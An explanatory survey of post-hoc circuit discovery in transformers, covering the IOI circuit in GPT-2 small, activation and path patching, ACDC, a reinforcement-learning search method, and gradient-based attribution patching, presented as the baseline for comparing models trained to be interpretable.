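# Post-hoc circuit discovery in transformers as the baseline for training-time interpretability

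## Circuits, and the comparison between ordinary models and models trained to be interpretable

Post-hoc circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the parts of a trained neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a network. The networks here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and searches the model for a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that carries out that behaviour.

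"Post-hoc" means that the search starts after training has ended, on a model whose developers did nothing to keep its circuits small or legible. In training-time interpretability, developers alter the architecture, the loss (the error that training minimises) or a later round of training to make the finished model easier to analyse. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from studies in which researchers run a circuit search on both the altered model and an ordinary one, then compare the circuits. Post-hoc discovery on ordinary models is therefore the baseline, and its weaknesses affect the comparison.

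### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, the logit, for every possible next token. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. Inside the model, each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that starts as an encoding of the token and changes from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back to the stream, which does no processing of its own.

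Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and these are the parts of the model that move information between tokens. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the stream at the current one. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the layer's neurons.

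Because every layer adds its output to the stream, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose survey is *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ is the encoding of the input tokens, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the two layers at depth $k$ wrote. Each attention term is itself a sum, with one part per head.

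This sum lets researchers treat the model as a graph. Each component's input has one term from each earlier component, so an experimenter can remove or replace one term without changing the others. The nodes of the graph are components, and an edge from one component to a later one represents what the earlier component adds to the later one's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its 144 heads and 12 MLP layers allow more than 11,000 edges.

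*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. To run a circuit, an experimenter knocks out every node outside it and looks at the resulting logits. Knocking out a node, also called ablation, means overwriting its activation (the value it computes on a given input) with something uninformative.

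Nodes can be smaller than whole heads or layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) divides the model as finely as its weight matrices allow. Its nodes are single neurons, single channels inside a head, and single reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight. By this count, the simplest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one dimension and writes one dimension, has three nodes and two edges. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses "edge" to mean a link between two token positions inside an attention head, so edge counts under these definitions are not directly comparable.

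Using fine units such as neurons creates its own problem, because a single neuron in an ordinary model often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Dimensions are certainly scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers together have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

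If superposition is right, a circuit made of neurons in an ordinary model will be large and untidy, because each relevant concept is spread across many neurons that also do unrelated work. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so neurons that respond to several concepts don't alone prove superposition.

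### A running example: indirect object identification

The most studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a version in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject and appears twice. Choosing whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause solves the task.

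Researchers mostly measure success by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model gives the right name the higher probability. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. Since probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability averaged only 49%, but a sentence like this can also continue with "the" or "his". The logit difference is unaffected by those continuations and by anything that raises both names' logits equally, so it isolates the choice between the two names.

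A circuit search usually needs a second, counterfactual prompt that matches the original except for a change that matters to the task. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes Mary the one who gives the apple and changes the correct answer to "John". The place, the object and the grammar stay the same, so any difference in activations between the two runs comes from the change in who is giving. An experimenter can then move activations from one run into the other and measure the effect on the logit difference.

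Other counterfactuals test different things. If Bob gives the apple, no name occurs twice and the prompt has no single right answer. Mueller and colleagues use this version for the circuit part of their benchmark. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, which also removes the repetition and leaves the grammar intact. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual defines the task "to a large extent". In their example, the counterfactual swaps one name for a random one, so the search looks for whatever makes the model choose the right name over a random name, which is not quite the same ability as producing the right name.

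With this set-up Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

### Searching an ordinary model, or training a different one

Nobody had trained GPT-2 small with that search in mind. Post-hoc discovery is attractive because it applies to any model whose internals are open to the researcher, including models already in use. But if a model does the task in a complicated way, even a perfect search would return a complicated circuit. Draye and colleagues attribute this difficulty to training, which gives a model no incentive to use simple algorithms.

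One response is to keep the model and train a second network to re-express its activations in cleaner units. Gao and colleagues object that circuits built this way may partly reflect the chosen abstraction rather than the model's own mechanism. They instead train a weight-sparse transformer, in which most weights are held at zero during training. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many places. Ordinary models, in which almost all weights are nonzero, are called "dense".

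Draye and colleagues start from a finished dense model and train it further, with a penalty on the number of links between tokens in its attention layers. This also counts as training-time interpretability, even though the original training was ordinary, because the circuit search runs on a model that training has altered for that purpose. Either way, the circuits belong to the altered model, and a further argument is needed to show that they apply to the dense models people actually use.

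### The comparison in four steps

How would one show that altered training made circuits simpler? Both groups follow the same outline, though they fill it in differently.

The comparisons first match the two models on capability, because a small circuit could otherwise reflect a weaker model. Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser at a fixed total size both worsens its predictions and shrinks its circuits. They therefore compare a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Draye and colleagues build the match into training by letting the penalty remove links only as long as the loss stays near a target. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, against 3.48 for the original model, and 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, against 2.25. Because the loss is averaged over all text, two models can match on it and still differ on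 the task under study.

Each team then runs the same discovery procedure on both models. Gao and colleagues attach an on/off switch to every node and train the switches so that few stay on while the task loss remains low. Draye and colleagues score each head or link by replacing its activation with the value from a counterfactual prompt and measuring the change in logit difference. They keep the highest-scoring heads and links and freeze everything else.

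The third step is to hold both circuits to the same standard of performance, because any circuit can be made smaller if it is allowed to do worse. Gao and colleagues require the circuits from both models to reach a loss of 0.15 on each of 20 small Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the correct completion. Draye and colleagues instead require each circuit to account for 90% of its own model's logit difference, so the absolute performance required depends on the model.

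They compare circuit sizes only after that. Gao and colleagues count edges and take the geometric mean over their tasks, so that one very large circuit doesn't dominate the average. They report circuits roughly 16 times smaller in the weight-sparse model. Draye and colleagues count heads and links separately, and their tasks include IOI.

### Choices that affect the result

The outcome is a ratio of two circuit sizes, and several decisions feed into it.

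The measured difference in circuit size depends heavily on the unit counted. For the same models and tasks, Draye and colleagues found that the sparse models' circuits were 1.4 to 4.5 times smaller when counted in heads and 5.4 to 97 times smaller when counted in links between tokens.

Researchers also have to choose the value that replaces an ablated activation, which can be zero, an average over some body of text, or the activation from a counterfactual prompt. Gao and colleagues use the average over the pretraining data. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and an average for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. The choice can change which parts appear to matter. In IOI, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) compares the three-random-names prompts with counterfactuals that exchange tokens symmetrically. A head that ranks second in importance with the random names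 drops out of the top 26 with the symmetric exchange, along with the three other heads of its type. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of search methods.

Researchers must also choose a search method. Seth and colleagues' toolkit alone contains thirteen algorithms. Some estimate the importance of every edge from gradients, some remove edges one at a time and check how much this harms performance, and some learn which parts to switch off. None tries every possible subset, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of components. A search therefore returns a circuit that meets the standard but may miss a smaller one that also does. The measured size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest such circuit, and this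 limit may be closer to the true minimum for one model than for the other.

How tight it is depends partly on tuning. Gao and colleagues' switch-training procedure has eight settings, including the learning rate and the weight given to circuit size, and an automatic tuner readjusts them for every combination of model and task. Each combination gets 32 rounds of tuning with eight pruning runs per round, for a total of 256 runs. Results are generally poor in the first rounds and much better towards the end. "The same procedure" means the same algorithm and tuning budget, with settings that differ between models.

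## Finding circuits by replacing activations

Most circuit searches repeat one experiment many times. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, overwrites one activation partway through, lets the later layers recompute from the new value, and measures how much the output changes. The meaning of the result depends on the replacement value and on which run it is inserted into.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual values

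The simplest replacement is zero, which amounts to deleting the component. Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small and got noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on an activation's usual level. If a neuron normally varies between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 puts the later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. The output may then change even if the variation between 9 and 11 has nothing to do with the task.

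Using the average instead (10 in this example) avoids that problem. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the averaged prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name occurs twice, which the model uses to do the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

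A counterfactual value comes from a single matched prompt, which the experimenter picks to change a particular piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where it represents the language of the prompt. The method can't detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts. For example, if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find the components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss any that represent that the answer should be a country.

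Counterfactual values are also realistic, in the sense that the component really does produce them on some input. An older technique created the second run by adding random noise to the encodings of key tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs that the noise disrupts the model's normal workings. One early head in GPT-2 small, which helps with IOI by detecting the repeated name, appeared to harm performance under noise, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They recommend swapping tokens instead. (A later alternative, optimal ablation, computes the replacement value by optimisation.)

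### Patching in two directions

Activation patching with a pair of prompts takes three runs. For IOI, the clean prompt is the original sentence and the corrupted prompt is the version in which Mary gives the apple. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. In the third run, the experimenter uses the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with its stored clean value.

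The resulting change in the output measure is the component's indirect effect. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues brought to language models in 2020. Changing the prompt changes the output by many routes, and the indirect effect is the part that travels through the chosen component. Zhang and Nanda normalise it by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

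Here LD is the logit difference. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The indirect effect is 1 − (−1) = 2 logits, out of a total gap of 3 − (−1) = 4, so patching this one activation restores half of the gap. A fraction of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The fraction is negative if the patch pushes the output further towards "John".

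The experiment also works in reverse, with an activation from the corrupted run overwriting its counterpart in the clean run. If the logit difference then falls from 3 to 1, the patch has removed half of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the original direction denoising, and they stress that the two are asymmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

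In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only the head in a run on random words doesn't recover the behaviour, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron does, because its stored value was computed from the clean head output and clean words. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron. In general, a restored activation includes the effects of every earlier component that fed into it, so a successful restoration doesn't show that those components are irrelevant.

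### From components to paths

Patching a whole component changes the input of everything after it, so it shows that the component matters but not which later components use its output. For example, a head might affect the answer only through a second head that reads from it, or it might affect the answer directly while the second head just adjusts the strength of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases.

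Path patching can, because it lets the change reach only a chosen receiver. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the sender is one attention head and the receiver is either an input to other heads or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all activations.
2. Do the same on the counterfactual prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its counterfactual value and every other head frozen at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
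4. Run the original prompt a last time, overwriting only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute normally.

Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route that passes through an intermediate head. MLP layers still recompute, so a "direct" path here runs through the residual stream and possibly MLPs.

The extra precision of path patching mattered in practice for IOI. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time, they detected at most one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, whichever corruption and measure they used. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

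### How the IOI circuit was found

Wang and colleagues published the circuit in 2022. Their work was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They worked backwards from the logits, first path-patching from every head to the output at the last position of the sentence. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others raised it.

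The first three put most of their attention weight on "Mary", 0.59 on average. To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team named these heads name movers. The other two heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculates that these negative name movers help the model hedge and so limit the loss when it is wrong.

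The team next used path patching to investigate why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with vectors from earlier positions. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which the team called S-inhibition heads, after S for subject. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John".

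These four heads carry two signals: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. By feeding them activations from sentences in which one signal was reversed and the other intact, Wang and colleagues could measure the two separately. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\, S_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{name}},$$

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

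One more step back led to the heads that detect the repetition. Some attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Others, called induction heads, attend to the word after the first "John" and depend on a further group that records at each position what the previous token was. The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
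| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

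Together they find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left, which is a procedure a person could follow.

With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. Each of the 26 heads contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference in a suitable test, some little more than that. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design an attack on the model. If the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

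The explanation covers only attention heads, since the MLP layers stayed in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads don't fully explain the computation.

### ACDC: automating the search

Finding that circuit took many rounds of patching, and a person decided what to test in each one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) that automates these rounds. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the size of the nodes, and interprets the result.

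ACDC starts with the full graph and removes edges as it works from the output back to the input:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. Begin at the output node and take its incoming edges one at a time.
3. Overwrite what the edge carries with its corrupted value, leave all earlier removals in force, and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. Compare the predictions with the full model's. If removing the edge has made the match worse by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays out. Otherwise it goes back in.
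5. Move to the next node towards the input and repeat. Nodes that no longer have a route to the output need no testing.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H'$ the subgraph without the edge under test, ACDC removes the edge when

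$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and the current divergence is 0.200. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.204, the edge is removed and 0.204 becomes the new reference. If removing the next edge would raise the divergence to 0.230, that edge stays. The threshold limits the increase at each step but not the total, so many small increases can add up.

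Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence to logit difference because a search can over-optimise logit difference. Some subgraphs for IOI reached logit differences above 15, several times the full model's, and a circuit that exceeds the model by that much doesn't describe it well.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC by checking whether it recovered circuits that people had already found. One was for the "greater-than" task, where GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered every type of component in it. But Conmy and colleagues' encoding of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it. The encoding may partly explain this low share, because it links every member of one group of components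 to every member of the next and probably includes connections that do nothing.

The IOI results were similar. At one threshold ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26, and these were sufficient for the task. It left out the negative name movers, which it didn't find at any threshold when the measure was the logit difference. With KL divergence it found them only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges and many heads that aren't in the published circuit. In 2023 this was good evidence that a program could do much of the tedious work, but the output depended heavily on the threshold and the measure.

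ACDC also takes a lot of compute, because every test needs a run of the model. A small IOI search took eight minutes on one data-centre GPU, and searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counted the forward passes (single runs of the model over the set of prompts) that ACDC needed on GPT-2 small. It needed between 3,401 and 19,940 across ten behaviours, including 11,918 for IOI. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and larger models have more edges and need more compute for each pass. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching of individual edges only on their smaller models, because it was impractical on the larger ones. Researchers usually reduce the computation by estimating the effects from gradients.

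### Where testing one part at a time fails

The cost would be worth paying if the tests reliably found every part that matters. They don't, and the reason is logical rather than computational. Consider two heads, A and B, that feed a later component. In one model the later component needs both, and in another either is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda work out what single-head tests would show:

| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
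|---|---|---|
| Both heads needed | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Either head enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

The result for B is the same. Each direction of patching therefore misses both heads in one of the two cases. In the upper left cell, A holds half of the necessary information, but restoring it has no effect because the other half is missing. This is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, that if a restored activation leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere".

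ACDC corrupts edges in a clean run, so it has trouble when either of two heads, A or B, is enough to produce the behaviour. If it tests A first, the behaviour doesn't change, so it removes A. A stays removed while ACDC tests B, so corrupting B makes the behaviour collapse, and ACDC keeps B. The returned circuit works but contains only one of the two heads, and the order of testing decides which. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a toy one-layer transformer in which two heads fed an MLP that computed a logical "or". ACDC recovered one of the two inputs.

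Real models contain this kind of redundancy. After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, including some that had contributed almost nothing before, and one of the negative name movers had begun to help. The team selected the eight backup name movers from these heads. They suggested that dropout might be the cause, but they didn't test this. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which favors models that tolerate missing parts.

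The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which later components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference, removing it would lower the total by only about 0.6, which is still detectable but makes the head look less than a third as important as it is. Path patching to the output avoids this distortion because it freezes the other heads, so they can't respond to the change.

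Faithfulness doesn't reveal the problem, because a circuit with only one of two redundant parts can perform as well as the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything that the model uses, then removing any set of heads $K$ from both should leave them performing about equally well:

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C,$$

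where $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model. A circuit that lacks a backup fails this test, because it collapses when $K$ includes the main part while the model carries on. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so the team could only sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. Even this carefully made circuit was therefore missing something that the model can use.

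Testing edges in pairs would catch some of these cases, but the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small form about 512 million pairs. Results from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark suggest that interactions matter in practice. Ranking edges by the exact effect of patching each one separately produced the circuits that best matched GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI. The same ranking did poorly on Qwen-2.5, a more recent model with half a billion parameters, where approximate methods that need less compute easily beat it. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the running time forced them to use fewer examples, and separate effects may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

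Wang and colleagues specified the token position at which each head acts, whereas ACDC in its usual form keeps or removes an edge at all positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that an edge may help at one position and hurt at another, so its scores nearly cancel when summed. An edge may also be essential at one position and useless elsewhere, so keeping it everywhere makes the circuit larger than necessary. Using a gradient-based method that scores each position separately, they found circuits for the greater-than task that had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-blind circuits and were about as faithful.

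Redundancy can also distort the comparison with a model trained to be interpretable. If the ordinary model is more redundant, pruning will discard more of its backup components. Its circuit will then look smaller than the machinery it has available, and the measured gap between the two models will be too small. If the model trained to be interpretable is more redundant, the gap will be too large. We can't tell these cases apart by comparing circuit sizes at equal faithfulness.

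### Learning how to search

ACDC has to run a new search for every behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka asked whether a program could learn a search procedure once and reuse it. The paper uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to a reward. The learned rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

The policy starts with a set of candidate edges in GPT-2 small. At each step, it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. Each removal step takes one forward pass, regardless of how many edges it removes. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the divergence with every edge cut, so 1 is a perfect match. When the policy chooses edges for a batch, it rescores the remaining edges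 after each pick, which gives it a chance to avoid removing two edges that matter only as a pair.

Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of IOI, greater-than and the completion of Python documentation. The policy was then frozen and used to find circuits for seven behaviours outside its training set, such as choosing the right pronoun or completing an acronym. The pronoun circuit had 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997, while the circuit for a simple logic puzzle had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826. Eighty more rounds of training on that puzzle reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.92. Policies trained from scratch on a single behaviour for two hundred rounds mostly produced larger circuits, by a median factor of 1.65, which suggests that some of what a policy learns about pruning transfers to new behaviours.

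However, ACDC usually finds smaller circuits than the policy. Khadka compared the methods on ten behaviours at a faithfulness of about 0.9, and ACDC's circuit was the smallest on nine of them. On the tenth, naming a country's capital, ACDC never got above 0.72. For IOI, ACDC needed 211 edges, while the policy kept 1,123 at a somewhat higher faithfulness of 0.96. The policy uses about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with ACDC's average of roughly 8,300. But training the policy took about 600,000 passes, so at these rates it would save passes overall only after about a hundred behaviours. The further training on a new behaviour takes another 40,000 passes, more than ACDC uses for its whole search.

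The policy also searches only part of the graph. The full graph's 32,000 edges would give it too many possible actions, so a gradient-based estimate first picks the 3,000 most promising edges. The policy improves on that ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it keeps would be left out of a circuit of the same size built from the top scores, and deleting them lowers faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. But the policy can't recover an edge that the estimate has discarded. Khadka had to exclude induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required around 16,000 candidate edges.

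## Estimating the effect of a replacement with gradients

The gradient-based estimate that narrowed Khadka's search to 3,000 edges is one of several faster approximations of activation patching. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, then extrapolate to the full replacement. They can score every component or edge in a few passes through the model, instead of running it again for each one, but the extrapolation can be badly wrong.

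### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed the basic method, attribution patching, in 2023. Let $m(a)$ be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation $a$ while the prompt stays fixed. If $a'$ is the replacement value, exact patching measures $m(a') - m(a)$. Attribution patching approximates this change with a straight line, keeping only the first-order term of a Taylor series:

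$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla m(a).$$

The gradient $\nabla m(a)$ holds one slope for each number in the activation. The estimated effect of a patch is the sum of each slope times the change in its number. For example, if an activation has two numbers, the patch would change them by −2 and 1, and their slopes are 0.5 and 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.7.

Backpropagation, which training uses to calculate how each weight affects the loss, also gives the slopes for every activation in the model in a single backward pass from the output. Attribution patching therefore takes one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass through the clean run, however many components the model has.

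### Scoring every edge at once

The same three passes can score edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, named this extension edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$, the score is

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v m,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to the receiver's input.

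One backward pass is enough to score thousands of edges because each receiver's input is a sum. A small increase in any one term raises the input by the same amount, so all edges into $v$ share the same gradient, which the backward pass has already computed. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the token encoding). It has 445 receiver inputs, because each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value (the information it copies). Combining the 157 stored differences with the 445 stored gradients gives scores for all 32,491 edges.

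EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many of the top edges as the researcher wants. Using the absolute value retains edges that make the right answer less likely, such as those from the negative name movers.

Syed and colleagues checked how well EAP recovered the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and the completion of Python documentation. EAP did better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. But EAP's estimates for individual edges were poor. On the documentation task, where the model was small enough to patch every edge exactly, the estimates and the exact effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27, and EAP overestimated the importance of edges by about a factor of two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes EAP's success to the ranking of the edges mattering more than their estimated magnitudes.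 A circuit of a given size does depend only on the ranking, but errors this large can also put edges in the wrong order. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

### When the slope is flat

The straight-line estimate can miss an effect entirely or overstate it when the function levels off. Let $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ until $a = 1$ and is constant after that. Moving $a$ from 2 to 0 lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the slope at $a = 2$ is 0, so attribution patching predicts (−2) × 0 = 0 and the component looks irrelevant. In the other direction, from 0 to 2, the slope at the start is 1, so the prediction is +2, twice the true change.

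KL divergence causes an extreme case of the same problem. It is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of 0. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

The remedy is to average the slope along the whole path from the old value to the new one. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path, from 2 to 1, and 1 for the second half, from 1 to 0. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × (−2) = −1, the correct answer. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced this technique, called integrated gradients, in 2017 to measure the importance of a network's inputs. In practice, a program averages the slope at a few points. Five evenly spaced samples at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 give an average of 0.4 and an estimate of −0.8, close to the correct −1.

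### EAP with integrated gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. Their version blends the model's inputs. It mixes the token encodings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients at every receiver:

$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_v m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{t}{T}(x - x')\right).$$

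Here $x$ and $x'$ are the encodings of the two prompts, and $T$ is the number of steps. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so the method takes about $T$ times as long as EAP. The team found that five steps were enough. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the model's output on a mixture differs from its output on the clean prompt, so the gradient is no longer zero.

A second variant, from Marks and colleagues in 2024, blends the outputs of components inside the model instead of the model's inputs. The computation it requires grows with the number of layers. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their own method.

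Neither of these faster variants reproduces the exact effect of replacing one activation, even with many steps. The guarantee behind the worked example holds only when one activation changes while the others stay fixed. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that when all activations change together, each edge's score also includes interactions with other components. Changing one head at a time avoids this but requires many more backward passes. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

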